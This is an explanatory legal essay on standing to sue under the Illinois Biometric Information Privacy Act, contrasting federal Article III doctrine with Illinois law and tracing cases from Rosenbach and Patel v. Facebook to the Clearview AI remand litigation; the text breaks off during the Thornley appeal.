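# Suing in state court without federal standing: the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act and the Clearview AI cases

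## The Illinois biometric law and the two tests for who may sue

The Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, regulates how private companies collect, keep and share fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and it lets people sue companies that break its rules. An Illinois court will hear such a suit even if the plaintiff lost no money and suffered no identity theft, because violating the act is enough. A federal court will hear it only if the plaintiff has suffered what federal law counts as a real injury. A complaint can therefore go forward in state court even when a federal court has no power to hear it. Plaintiffs' lawyers have used this difference deliberately, most openly against Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

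### What the Act requires

The legislature explained why it passed the Act in the opening findings. Large companies had chosen Chicago and other places in Illinois to test new biometric payment systems, including finger scanners at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. People can replace a leaked social security number, but someone whose fingerprint leaks "has no recourse". The legislature also found that the full consequences of the technology were not yet known.

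The Act defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Photographs, signatures and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour are not identifiers. "Biometric information" is anything based on an identifier and used to identify a person, however a company converts or stores it, so the Act still covers a fingerprint that has been converted into a string of numbers. The Act's duties apply to private entities. It exempts state and local agencies, their contractors while working for them, and financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

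Section 15 sets out the duties. Under subsection (a), a company that holds biometric data must publish a written policy with a retention schedule and rules for permanent destruction. It must destroy the data once they have served their original purpose or three years after the person's last dealing with the company, whichever comes first. Under subsection (b), before a company collects, buys or otherwise obtains someone's biometric data, it must tell that person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must receive a signed release.

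Subsection (c) bars a company from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from the data, even if the person consents. Subsection (d) allows a company to disclose the data only if the person consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person asked for, if a law or ordinance requires it, or if a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena. Under subsection (e) the company must protect the data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information such as account numbers and PINs.

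A company can break several of these rules without anyone feeling a loss. If it never publishes a retention policy, or scans a thumb without the paperwork, the data may still sit safely on its own server for years. Whether the person whose thumb it was can sue depends first on section 20, which gives a right of action to "any person aggrieved by a violation of this Act". That person may sue in a state circuit court, or in federal district court as a supplemental claim, meaning a state-law claim that travels with a federal one. A plaintiff who wins can recover, for each violation, $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or actual damages where those are higher. The fixed sums are liquidated damages, which a defendant owes without proof of loss. The court may also award lawyers' fees and order the company to change its conduct. (The legislature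 narrowed the counting of violations in 2024.)

### The federal test

Article III of the U.S. Constitution confines the federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Out of those words the U.S. Supreme Court has developed the doctrine of standing, which determines whether a particular plaintiff may bring a claim at all, whatever its merits. Flaherty and Ogren, in *The New Standing Doctrine, Judicial Federalism, and the Problem of Forumless Claims*, take the modern test from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a decision of 1992. It has three parts:

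1. The plaintiff has suffered an injury in fact, or is about to.
2. The defendant's conduct caused the injury.
3. A ruling in the plaintiff's favour would redress it.

The injury must be particularized, meaning it affects the plaintiff personally and not just as a member of the public. It must also be concrete, meaning it actually exists.

The U.S. Supreme Court made concreteness a separate requirement in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a "people search engine" that compiled profiles of people from many databases. Thomas Robins found errors in his own profile and sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that requires credit-reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. The federal appeals court in California let him proceed, reasoning that Spokeo had violated his own statutory rights and not just other people's. Justice Alito, writing for six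 justices, said this showed only that the injury was personal to Robins, and that the appeals court still had to decide whether it was concrete.

In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Justice Alito wrote that an injury can be concrete without being tangible, and that judges deciding which intangible harms qualify should look to history and to the judgment of Congress. But a plaintiff cannot rely on a "bare procedural violation" that caused no real harm. Alito gave the example of a credit agency that reports the wrong zip code. The agency may have broken the statute, but it is hard to see how the error hurts anyone. According to Justia's summary of the case, the Court accepted that violating a procedural right can sometimes be enough of an injury without any further harm, and it did not decide whether Robins had been injured.

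Five years later, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* narrowed that gap. A car dealer had refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a report from TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of security threats. He sued on behalf of himself and others the same software had flagged. As Flaherty and Ogren recount, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to outside businesses. The false alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in its internal files. TransUnion had made the same mistake about everyone, in breach of the same statute, but the Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for it.

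Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact," so a statutory violation alone does not give a plaintiff standing in federal court. Physical and financial harms readily qualify as injuries in fact, but an intangible harm qualifies only if it bears "a close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally treated as grounds for a lawsuit. Sending a false report to a stranger resembles defamation, but an unsent file does not, because defamation requires publication, as Larkin points out in *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*. The danger that TransUnion might send the files later could have supported a request for an injunction, but not damages.

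Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. He would have found standing whenever a defendant violates an individual right that Congress has created and allowed people to enforce. Kagan did not go so far in her separate dissent. National Review reported that she would have overridden Congress's permission to sue only where Congress could not reasonably have thought that the suit would help compensate or prevent a harm.

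Thomas's dissent ended with a footnote that matters more for BIPA than the rest of his opinion. He suggested that the decision "might actually be a pyrrhic victory for TransUnion". As Larkin relays his reasoning, consumers could take the same claims to state courts, defendants would be unable to move the cases to federal court, and only state judges would hear this kind of class action. The majority's holding does not contradict this, because Kavanaugh accepted that Congress may create a right to sue without concrete harm and denied only that a federal court could hear the suit.

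### Standing in the Illinois courts

Article III defines the judicial power of the United States, which state courts do not exercise. State courts have general jurisdiction, so they can hear any kind of dispute unless a rule excludes it. Flaherty and Ogren cite *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in 1989 that the case-or-controversy limit does not apply to state courts even when they decide questions of federal law. A BIPA claim is even easier to justify hearing in state court, because a state legislature created the right and state courts are the ordinary place to enforce it.

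A state may still choose to copy the federal rule, and Flaherty and Ogren count twenty-two states whose standing rules repeat language from *Lujan*. A Florida appeals court, for instance, acknowledged that Article III did not bind it but found the federal cases persuasive. It dismissed a claim under a federal law on printed card receipts, so Thomas's footnote would be little help to a plaintiff there.

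Flaherty and Ogren put Illinois on the same list. Illinois does share some of the vocabulary, but the listing is misleading about its law. In *Fausett v. Walgreen Company* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court reviewed its own decisions and reaffirmed that federal standing doctrine does not control in Illinois. In *Greer v. Illinois Housing Development Authority* (1988), owners of property near a planned apartment block for very poor tenants in Chicago challenged a state agency's decision to finance it. The agency wanted the court to adopt a federal test that requires both an injury and an interest within the "zone" that the statute protects. The court declined to add the second requirement and said it had no obligation to follow federal law on standing.

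Federal courts treat standing as a matter of jurisdiction, so the judge must consider it even if neither side raises it. *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), a case about caps on malpractice damages, noted that in Illinois lack of standing is instead an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove. A plaintiff in Illinois state court therefore does not have to start by showing an injury.

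Illinois law also has two kinds of standing. Common-law standing is the judge-made rule for cases in which no statute specifies who may sue. It requires an actual or threatened injury that is "distinct and palpable", fairly traceable to the defendant, and substantially likely to be prevented or redressed by the relief the plaintiff seeks. This test resembles the one in *Lujan*. Statutory standing applies where the legislature has created a right of action and specified who may use it and on what conditions. For example, the Illinois statute on wills allows any "interested person" to contest a will and includes heirs in the definition, so an heir need not show anything further.

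BIPA's phrase "any person aggrieved" falls under the statutory test for standing. The court confirmed this in *Fausett*, where it held that a plaintiff could not sue under a federal statute with no comparable phrase. Whether a BIPA plaintiff may sue therefore depends almost entirely on what "aggrieved" means.

### Moving a case between the two systems

The plaintiff chooses where to file, but a defendant can often move a case from state to federal court, in a step called removal. Removal is allowed only if the federal court could have heard the case originally. If the judge finds that it could not, he or she orders a remand, sending the case back to state court.

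BIPA is a state law, so a defendant who wants to move a case to federal court usually needs a ground other than the subject of the claim. The Class Action Fairness Act (CAFA) provides one for large class actions when more than $5 million is at stake and at least one plaintiff and one defendant come from different states. BIPA's fixed damages make that threshold easy to reach. One negligent violation per person, at $1,000 each, is enough for a class of 5,001 people to pass it, and a class of 1,001 passes it at $5,000 each.

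A company that removes a case under CAFA must still show that the plaintiff has standing under Article III, because standing is part of federal jurisdiction. The defendant, who would normally deny that it hurt anyone, must therefore argue that the plaintiff has a concrete injury, while a plaintiff who prefers state court has good reason to disclaim one. If the plaintiff wins on this point, the case goes back to state court, whereas a suit first filed in federal court would be dismissed. The plaintiffs in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* drafted their complaint with this in mind.

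None of that would help a plaintiff if Illinois courts also required harm beyond a violation of the law. Until 2019 it was unclear whether they did.

### A thumbprint at Six Flags

In May or June 2014, Alexander Rosenbach, aged 14, went on a school trip to Six Flags Great America, an amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. His mother, Stacy Rosenbach, had bought him a season pass online, and he had to finish signing up in person. Staff had him scan his thumb at a security checkpoint, and he collected a card at a nearby office to use with the print. When he came home and his mother asked for the paperwork, he told her there was none because the park did "it all by fingerprint now".

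Six Flags had not told Alexander or his mother in writing why it wanted his fingerprint or how long it would keep it, and neither had signed a release. Alexander never went back to the park. Six Flags kept his data and had no public policy on when it would destroy such data. In January 2016 his mother sued under BIPA in the circuit court of Lake County, on behalf of Alexander and other pass holders, for damages and an injunction. She said she would not have bought the pass had she known, but she did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print.

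Six Flags asked the trial judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Alexander had suffered no actual injury. The judge refused, but later asked the appellate court whether someone whose only injury was a breach of the notice-and-consent rules in section 15(b) could claim liquidated damages as a person "aggrieved", and whether that person could seek an injunction.

The Appellate Court of Illinois, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2017), answered no to both questions. It reasoned mainly that if the legislature had wanted every "technical violation" to be actionable, it could have left out the word "aggrieved" and made companies liable for any breach. The court took this argument from a Wisconsin decision about a mortgage broker who had failed to hand over a disclosure form, and found support in a federal trial court's ruling that a BIPA plaintiff had to show some adverse effect.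 The appellate court required some harm, though not necessarily financial harm.

This was a reasonable reading, but Illinois judges disagreed about it. Another district of the appellate court rejected the same argument in 2018, in a case against a tanning salon. Business groups and privacy organisations both filed briefs when Rosenbach appealed.

On January 25, 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* Chief Justice Karmeier began by showing that the legislature states a requirement of harm when it wants one, as in the state's Consumer Fraud Act, which requires a private plaintiff to allege actual damage. The AIDS Confidentiality Act instead gives a claim to any person "aggrieved" by a violation, and Illinois courts had not required actual damages under it. BIPA's wording is almost identical to that of the AIDS Confidentiality Act.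 Karmeier conceded that this similarity did not settle the matter, since one word can mean different things in different statutes.

Karmeier put more weight on the settled legal meaning of "aggrieved". In 1913 the same court had held that a person is aggrieved "when a legal right is invaded by the act complained of", or when the act affects that person's financial interests. Illinois courts had repeated the definition ever since, and the legislature presumably knew it when it passed the biometric law in 2008. Karmeier thought dictionaries supported this meaning too, but the appellate court had consulted a later edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* than he did and had taken its phrase about legal rights "adversely affected" to imply actual harm. The dictionaries therefore could not decide the case, and the century of precedent is the better argument. Karmeier did not directly answer the objection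 that his reading made "aggrieved" redundant, but under that reading the word still limits the right to sue to people whose own biometric data the violation concerns.

The remaining reasons came from the Act's purpose. BIPA gives people the power to refuse before a company takes their data, Karmeier wrote, and a company that skips the notice and the release takes that power away. The legislature meant to prevent that harm, and calling it "technical" misunderstands what the Act protects. Private lawsuits are also the only way to enforce the Act. If people had to wait until someone misused their fingerprints, they could sue only after the damage could no longer be undone, and companies would have much less reason to comply beforehand. The court thought compliance should cost little compared with that damage. It concluded that, beyond the violation itself, "no additional consequences need be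 pleaded or proved."

The court had only interpreted a word in a state statute. It did not find Six Flags liable; nobody disputed the violations for the purposes of the appeal, and the case went back to Lake County. The court also did not decide anything about Article III. Section 20 mentions federal district court, but a state legislature cannot expand the power of federal judges, just as Congress could not in *TransUnion*. The law blog Inside Privacy promptly noted that a federal court in northern Illinois had recently suggested that BIPA claims without "actual" harm might fail under *Spokeo*, and it said *Rosenbach* might have only a limited effect in federal courts.

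One passage of the opinion did go further than the question required. Karmeier wrote that the injury "is real and significant", and quoted in support a federal trial judge in California, who had written in a suit against Facebook that a person's biometric privacy "vanishes into thin air" when a company ignores the Act's procedures. Under *Spokeo*, federal judges were to weigh a legislature's judgment about which intangible harms are real, and the Illinois Supreme Court had now described its own legislature's judgment.

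## When federal courts treat biometric collection as an injury

When Chief Justice Karmeier quoted the Facebook suit, it was already on appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), three judges of that court held that a company injures people in the sense Article III requires when it maps their faces without their consent.

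### How Facebook turned photographs into templates

In 2010, Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for users to tag in photographs. Users could already tag friends themselves, which attached the friend's name and a link to their profile. As the Ninth Circuit described it, the software found the faces in an uploaded photograph and computed a "face signature" from measurements that make a face unique, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and ears. It then compared the signature with Facebook's stored face templates, which are signatures already linked to users' profiles, and suggested a tag if it found a match. Facebook kept a template for each user who had been tagged in at least one photograph, unless the user had opted out or failed certain other criteria.

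Three Illinois users, Nimesh Patel, Adam Pezen and Carlo Licata, complained that Facebook had done this without the written notice and release that section 15(b) requires or the retention schedule that section 15(a) requires. James Donato, a federal trial judge in California, let them represent every Facebook user in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a template after June 7, 2011. The class left out people whose faces the software had scanned but whose templates Facebook had not stored.

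Facebook replied that the users were describing a bare procedural violation. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the appeal, Facebook argued that the users alleged unlawful collection of their data but no actual damages.

### The court's two questions

Judge Sandra Ikuta took her test from the Ninth Circuit's second ruling in the *Spokeo* case, after the U.S. Supreme Court had sent it back. A court first asks whether the legislature wrote the rule to protect people's concrete interests rather than purely procedural rights. If so, it asks whether the alleged violations harmed those interests or put them at material risk. Two earlier cases show which violations qualify. A telemarketer who texts people without consent disturbs the peace that the law protects, so the recipients can sue. A car park that prints a bank card's full expiry date on a receipt breaks a rule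 meant to prevent identity theft, but if only the cardholder sees the receipt, the cardholder cannot sue because the interest behind the rule has not been affected.

To answer the first question, Ikuta looked for an old harm that resembled the new one. She began with an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who argued that past court decisions already implied a general right to privacy. Courts later recognised such a right, and treatises divided it into four torts (civil wrongs for which a person can claim damages). One of them, intrusion upon seclusion, covers unreasonable intrusion into someone's solitude or private affairs.

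Ikuta then turned to the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The U.S. Supreme Court had found new threats to privacy in thermal imaging of homes, long-term GPS tracking, searches of mobile phones and records of a phone's location. These cases did not bind Facebook, a private company, but Ikuta used them to show that technology can make an old kind of intrusion much more powerful. With a template, Facebook could pick a person out of the hundreds of millions of photographs users uploaded each day, and work out where they had been and with whom. She thought it likely that software could one day identify the same person from a street camera, and added that a template might unlock someone's phone. The Illinois legislature's findings and the decision in *Rosenbach* also persuaded her that BIPA protects a real interest.

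The answer to the first question made the second easy. BIPA protects the right not to have a company collect and use one's biometric data, so the court held that doing this without consent "would necessarily violate" that right. Creating and keeping the template was "the very substantive harm targeted by BIPA", and the users did not have to wait for a leak before suing. Under the law of intrusion, an intruder is likewise liable even if the intrusion has no further consequences.

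Ikuta also let the case continue as a class action. Facebook argued that because its servers were outside Illinois, a court would have to examine each user's case to determine where the violation took place. She thought a judge could decide that for the whole class at once. She also found no sign in the Act that the legislature would object to a very large award.

Facebook asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, and the justices declined in a one-sentence order on January 21, 2020 (*Facebook, Inc. v. Patel*). The denial left the ruling in force without endorsing it. Facebook later settled for $650 million, according to Retail Customer Experience, a trade news site. Federal court can therefore be a very good place for BIPA plaintiffs who have standing.

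### The basketball players who agreed to a scan

The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook’s Article III Argument; Biometric Lawsuit Will Proceed* (2019) that the Ninth Circuit's decision created a split between the federal appeals courts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had ruled the other way in *Vigil v. Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as *Santana v. Take-Two*, after another plaintiff.

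Take-Two publishes basketball video games in which players can put their own faces on athletes. Before Ricardo and Vanessa Vigil could use the feature, they had to press "continue" to agree to an on-screen notice that other players would see their "face scan" and might record it. Each then held their face 6 to 12 inches from a camera and slowly turned their head from side to side. The scan took about 15 minutes.

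The Second Circuit asked nearly the same two questions as Ikuta later did, and assumed that BIPA exists to prevent the unauthorised collection, use or disclosure of biometric data. But it did not consider the Vigils' scans unauthorised. Take-Two had left out only the word "geometry", and anyone who went through that procedure would have known that the camera was scanning their face. The company had not said how long it would keep the scans, but the Vigils did not allege that it would keep them too long. The judges found the claim that Take-Two sent scans unencrypted over the open internet "somewhat thornier", but rejected it because the Vigils had not shown a material risk that outsiders would obtain the data.

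The conflict with *Patel* is smaller than it looks. The Vigils had agreed on screen to an obvious scan, while the Facebook users alleged that the company had built templates from their photographs without asking. The Second Circuit's ruling is also a summary order, which has no precedential effect. The dismissal also left the Vigils free to sue elsewhere. The trial judge had ruled that they were not "aggrieved" under BIPA, but the Second Circuit set that ruling aside because a federal court without jurisdiction cannot decide what the state law means.

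### Which duty, and what the plaintiff says happened

The Seventh Circuit hears federal appeals from Illinois, so its rulings affect more BIPA cases than any other appeals court's. In three decisions in 2019 and 2020, it assessed standing separately for each duty and each allegation rather than giving one answer for the whole Act.

The first, *Miller v. Southwest Airlines* (2019), concerned union bargaining far more than privacy. Airline workers who clocked in with their fingerprints sued, alleging that the airlines had not obtained their consent and lacked retention policies. The workers belonged to unions, which bargain with employers over how workers clock in, so a win could force the airlines to change the system or pay higher wages to keep it. The court found that prospect concrete enough for standing and did not decide whether the risk of someone misusing the fingerprints would have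 been enough by itself.

Christine Bryant, who had no such union claim, worked at an Illinois call centre whose cafeteria had vending machines that took no cash. During her induction, her employer told her to set up an account with her fingerprint. She did so and used the machines regularly. In 2019 she sued their owner, Compass Group, in state court in Cook County. Compass removed the case to federal court, and Bryant asked the judge to send it back, arguing that she had no concrete injury. The judge agreed, as most federal trial judges in the circuit had in similar cases.

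In the Seventh Circuit's *Christine Bryant v. Compass Group U.S.A., Inc* (2020), Chief Judge Diane Wood remarked on the "role reversal" that removal had caused. Compass, the defendant, cited *Rosenbach* to show that it had injured its customer. Wood did not think *Rosenbach* settled the federal question, but she agreed with Compass that Bryant had standing. She borrowed a distinction from Justice Thomas's separate opinion in *Spokeo* between people who enforce their own rights and people who enforce the public's. She reasoned that Bryant's fingerprint was her own, and that taking it without informed consent was "much like an act of trespass". Her second reason was that Compass had withheld information that Bryant was entitled to weigh before deciding, and that might have led her to bring her own lunch instead.

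This second reason is hard to reconcile with the New York ruling. Bryant knew that a machine was scanning her finger, just as the Vigils knew about the camera. Wood distinguished their case by saying that they had given as much consent as one could imagine. Yet Take-Two had not told them how long it would keep their scans, which Wood thought a customer needed to know. The New York judges wanted reason to believe that the missing information would have changed the Vigils' decision, while Wood thought it was enough that Bryant had lost the chance to decide.

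Bryant's other claim failed the federal standing test. Compass had not published a retention policy, but it owed the duty to publish one to the public generally, and Bryant did not say how the omission had hurt her in particular. A few weeks later, the Seventh Circuit (2020) amended the opinion to clarify that this part concerned only the failure to publish a policy, not a failure to follow one.

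Raven Fox's case depended on that difference. Fox worked for an automotive supplier in Chicago from 2012 to 2019, clocking in and out with a scan of her hand. She alleged that the company had never destroyed the scan after she left, and had shared it with an outside firm that ran the database. In the Seventh Circuit's *Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems, LLC* (2020), Chief Judge Diane Sykes reasoned that if collecting a handprint unlawfully invades someone's privacy, keeping it unlawfully does too. Sykes distinguished an earlier case, in which a former customer had no standing to sue a cable company for keeping their address and social security number, because biometric data cannot be changed once compromised. Like the airline workers, Fox also had standing because a union had represented her.

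| Case | Duty | What the plaintiff alleged | Concrete and personal injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miller* (2019) | 15(a) and 15(b) | Airlines scanned union members' fingerprints without consent or a retention policy | Yes, because the outcome could change working conditions |
| *Bryant* (2020) | 15(b) | Compass took a fingerprint without written notice and release | Yes |
| *Bryant* (2020) | 15(a) | Compass published no retention policy | No |
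| *Fox* (2020) | 15(a) | An employer kept a handprint after the worker left | Yes |

### Why companies argued that they had caused an injury

*Patel*'s ruling that unconsented collection is an injury helps plaintiffs, but it also helps defendants who want to move a case out of state court. A defendant that removes a case and then disputes the injury can undermine its own removal, as Facebook's case shows. Licata sued in Illinois state court, and Facebook removed his case under CAFA in 2015. A year later, just after *Spokeo*, the company argued that he and the other plaintiffs had no concrete injury. If that argument had succeeded, Licata would have had a strong argument for returning to state court.

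Within days, the law firm Orrick predicted that Wood's decision would make it easier for defendants to keep BIPA claims in federal court (*Seventh Circuit Bolsters Article III Standing*, 2020). Airlines and employers had a particular reason to want this. Once the airline workers' case was in federal court, the Seventh Circuit held that federal labour law displaced their BIPA claims and that they had to go to an adjustment board. In Fox's case, Sykes sent the question of whether federal labour law displaced her claim back to the trial judge, remarking that the answer seemed to follow from *Miller*. Fox's former employer had therefore won the appeal by proving that she had an injury, and could now expect to defeat her claim. Removal does not always defeat the claim, however. Compass and a retail technology firm later agreed to pay $6.8 million to settle Bryant's case, the National Law Review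 reported.

Wood's ruling also allowed a lawsuit to be split, with the consent claim staying in federal court and the claim about the unpublished policy returning to state court. After the ruling, plaintiffs who wanted to stay in state court knew which allegations to leave out.

### After *TransUnion*

All of these rulings came before *TransUnion* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required an injury to closely match a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. The Ninth Circuit considered Facebook's software again in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), but it did not test *Patel* against *TransUnion*, which Judge Ryan Nelson did not cite.

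Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software made face signatures from them. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to require a company to get consent from strangers. On appeal, Judge Nelson disagreed, because Section 15(b) protects "a person's or a customer's" data and so covers people who have no dealings with the company.

Zellmer lost anyway, because Facebook had never stored a template of him. A product manager explained that a signature is a string of numbers that exists for a fraction of a second, reveals no facial measurements, and cannot be turned back into a face. The court in *Patel* had described signatures differently, but it was deciding standing on the users' allegations. Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict age and gender, but those do not identify anyone, and the system had once matched him to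 a woman. Nelson concluded that a scan that cannot identify a person is not a biometric identifier, so Facebook had not violated section 15(b). Zellmer also lacked standing to complain about the missing retention policy, since it affected him no more than anyone else in Illinois. Nelson wrote that *Patel* was different because Facebook had made templates of the users in that case.

*Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the court for conflating standing with the merits. The criticism is fair for the retention claim, where Nelson relied partly on his finding that Facebook held no biometric data. The distinction matters because a dismissal for lack of standing leaves a state court free to hear the claim, while a judgment on the merits generally ends it.

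*Patel* faced a harder test in the Ninth Circuit's *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). Ashley Popa sued under a Pennsylvania wiretapping law after browsing a pet-supply retailer's website that used Microsoft software to record visitors' clicks and mouse movements. Judge Jed Rakoff compared the recording to a shop assistant watching which aisles customers visit. Popa had argued that breaking any statute that protects privacy is an injury. Rakoff answered that there was "no free-roaming privacy right at common law", only four separate torts, and that a plaintiff must show a harm like the one a particular tort covers. He also said that *TransUnion* does not support sorting statutes into procedural and substantive ones, which the Ninth Circuit had done in an earlier case about video-viewing records.

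Rakoff did not mention *Patel*, but Ikuta had relied on that earlier case. The first of her two questions uses the distinction he rejected, and her statement that a template made without consent "necessarily" injures someone resembles the automatic rule he refused to adopt. Her predictions about street cameras and unlocked phones now carry less weight because *TransUnion* does not allow damages for a risk that has not come about.

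The result in *Patel* can probably stand without any of this. Facebook's templates stayed on the company's servers, as did the credit files that TransUnion never sent to anyone. But those files caused no recognised harm because defamation, unlike intrusion upon seclusion, requires publication. A stronger objection is that intrusion must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and these users had put their photographs on Facebook themselves. Still, posting a picture for friends is different from letting a company compute a template that can identify one's face anywhere, and Rakoff left room for cases about information more sensitive than a preference in pet food. Much may depend on how closely the harm must match the old tort. Some appeals courts require a plaintiff to satisfy the tort's elements, while others require only the same kind of harm, and Rakoff did not choose between these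 approaches.

Standing for claims about keeping data is harder to establish in the Ninth Circuit. Rakoff relied on a 2023 decision that the government's retention of illegally obtained records is not an injury by itself. It is therefore doubtful that courts there would accept Sykes's reasoning in *Fox* unless the original collection was also unlawful.

Trial judges in California have applied the new ruling firmly to web tracking. In April 2026 one dismissed a suit over a news site's collection of IP addresses, locations and browser types, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026). Another applied it in a case against the ticket seller SeatGeek, a decision that Burns (2026) welcomed as good news for website operators in *Post-Popa v. Microsoft, Courts in California Keep the Standing Bar High*. But Burns describes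 the rule as one for "routine, non-sensitive web tracking", which is hard to apply to a stored map of someone's face.

If the Ninth Circuit abandoned *Patel*, companies would gain less than they might hope, because plaintiffs whose cases the companies had removed to federal court could continue them in state court.

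## How the Clearview plaintiffs pleaded their way back to state court

By the spring of 2020, the Seventh Circuit had not yet ruled on standing under section 15(c) of BIPA, which bars companies from selling or otherwise profiting from people's biometric data. Three Illinois residents sued under that subsection alone and declared that its violation had not injured them. They made this declaration to keep the case in Illinois state court.

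### A search engine for faces

Clearview AI, founded in 2017, copies ("scrapes") photographs from public web pages, including pages on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Venmo. Its software computes a face template from each photograph and stores the template with details such as when and where the photograph was taken. To identify someone, a customer uploads a photograph, and the software compares the face in it with the stored templates. Judge Diane Wood explained in *Thornley v. Clearview AI, Inc.* (2021) that if there is a match, the customer receives the matching photograph and learns which site it came from, but does not receive the template.

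Clearview does not know who the people in its database are. Customers identify them by following the links, according to *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion and Memorandum* (2024), filed by Loevy & Loevy, the law firm that leads the federal class action against the company. Judge David Hamilton (2026) noted in *In re Clearview AI* that the linked pages can also reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion.

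Few people had heard of Clearview until January 18, 2020, when the New York Times described its database of three billion images. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the database in the previous year, along with a few private companies. By October 2021 it held about ten billion images. Loevy & Loevy filed the first lawsuit in federal court in Chicago four days after the article, and others soon followed.

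### Two complaints in ten weeks

On March 19, 2020, Melissa Thornley filed a class action in the Circuit Court of Cook County, the state court that covers Chicago, alleging violations of sections 15(a), 15(b) and 15(c). Clearview removed the case to federal court. Shortly before, the Seventh Circuit had held in *Bryant* that taking biometric data without informed consent is a concrete injury, so Clearview had good reason to expect that Thornley's section 15(b) claim would keep the case in federal court. Six days after the removal, she and her co-plaintiffs dropped the suit, as Clearview AI (2021) recounted in a later motion.

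The federal rules let a plaintiff withdraw a case early without the judge's permission and file it again. A second withdrawal of the same claim counts as a defeat on the merits, so Thornley had only one chance to redraft.

Thornley returned to Cook County on May 27 with a complaint that, by Clearview AI's account, largely repeated the first but made only the section 15(c) claim. She changed the class from all Illinois residents in the database to current Illinois citizens whose data had been there without their knowledge between January 1, 2016 and January 17, 2020, the day before the Times article. Class members also had to have "suffered no injury" from the violation of section 15(c) "other than statutory aggrievement". Thornley and her two co-plaintiffs, Deborah Benjamin-Koller and Josue Herrera, made the same concession about themselves.

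The phrase "statutory aggrievement" relied on *Rosenbach*'s reading of "person aggrieved." The plaintiffs disclaimed only further injury from the sale of the data, not injury from the scraping itself.

Clearview removed the case to federal court again. Thornley asked for a remand, conceding that the suit met the thresholds in CAFA, the federal statute on large class actions, but denying that she had an injury under Article III. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Faces Biometric Privacy Claims in Illinois Court* (2020) reported that Sharon Johnson Coleman, a federal trial judge in Chicago, ruled for Thornley on October 23, 2020, because Thornley had "purposely narrowed" her claims. Clearview objected that the plaintiffs were manipulating their claims, but Coleman replied that "a plaintiff is the master of her own complaint", according to Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy suit against Clearview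 AI remanded to state court*. CAFA lets appeals courts choose whether to review remand orders, and the Seventh Circuit agreed to hear Clearview's appeal.

### Why Clearview could not agree with Thornley

Because Clearview had removed the case, it had to prove that it had injured Thornley, while Thornley insisted that it had not. Wood called this a "peculiar line-up".

A defendant in Clearview's position might prefer to agree that nobody was hurt and ask the federal judge to dismiss the suit. SP Plus, which runs car parks at Dayton International Airport, tried this after Kathryn Collier and Benjamin Seitz sued it in Cook County for printing card expiry dates on their receipts. Because their claim rested on a federal statute, SP Plus could remove the case to federal court. A week after doing so, it asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had alleged no concrete injury. The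 judge refused to send the case back to state court and gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend their complaint. When they did not, the judge dismissed the case "with prejudice", which would have barred them from suing again.

The Seventh Circuit undid the dismissal in *Kathryn Collier v. SP Plus Corporation* (2018). SP Plus had argued, in effect, that the federal statute allowed it to remove the case and that it could then challenge jurisdiction like any other defendant. But to remove the case, the company had to show that the plaintiffs had standing. The removal statute also requires the judge to remand a case if jurisdiction turns out to be missing "at any time before final judgment." The dismissal with prejudice was also wrong because it decided the merits, which a court without jurisdiction cannot do.

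The judges added that SP Plus's "dubious strategy" had wasted a lot of the federal courts' time. Locke Lord's *Seventh Circuit Warns Defendants Not to Remove* (2018) described the decision as a thinly veiled warning to other defendants. The Seventh Circuit later applied the same rule to a federal agency that runs shops for the armed forces, according to Public Citizen's *FACTA, Standing, and Federal Defendants*. A defendant who removes a case and then wins on standing therefore usually ends up back in state court.

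A remand helps plaintiffs only if the state court will hear their claim. The Seventh Circuit left that question to the Illinois courts, where a claim under the same card-receipt law later failed in *Fausett* (2025), but BIPA claims do not face that obstacle.

### A ban on a market

The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal on January 4, 2021, and upheld the remand ten days later. Wood, who had also written *Bryant*, began with the rule that standing depends on the plaintiff's allegations as well as the statute. The court had already reached opposite results under section 15(a) in *Bryant* and *Fox*, where the allegations differed.

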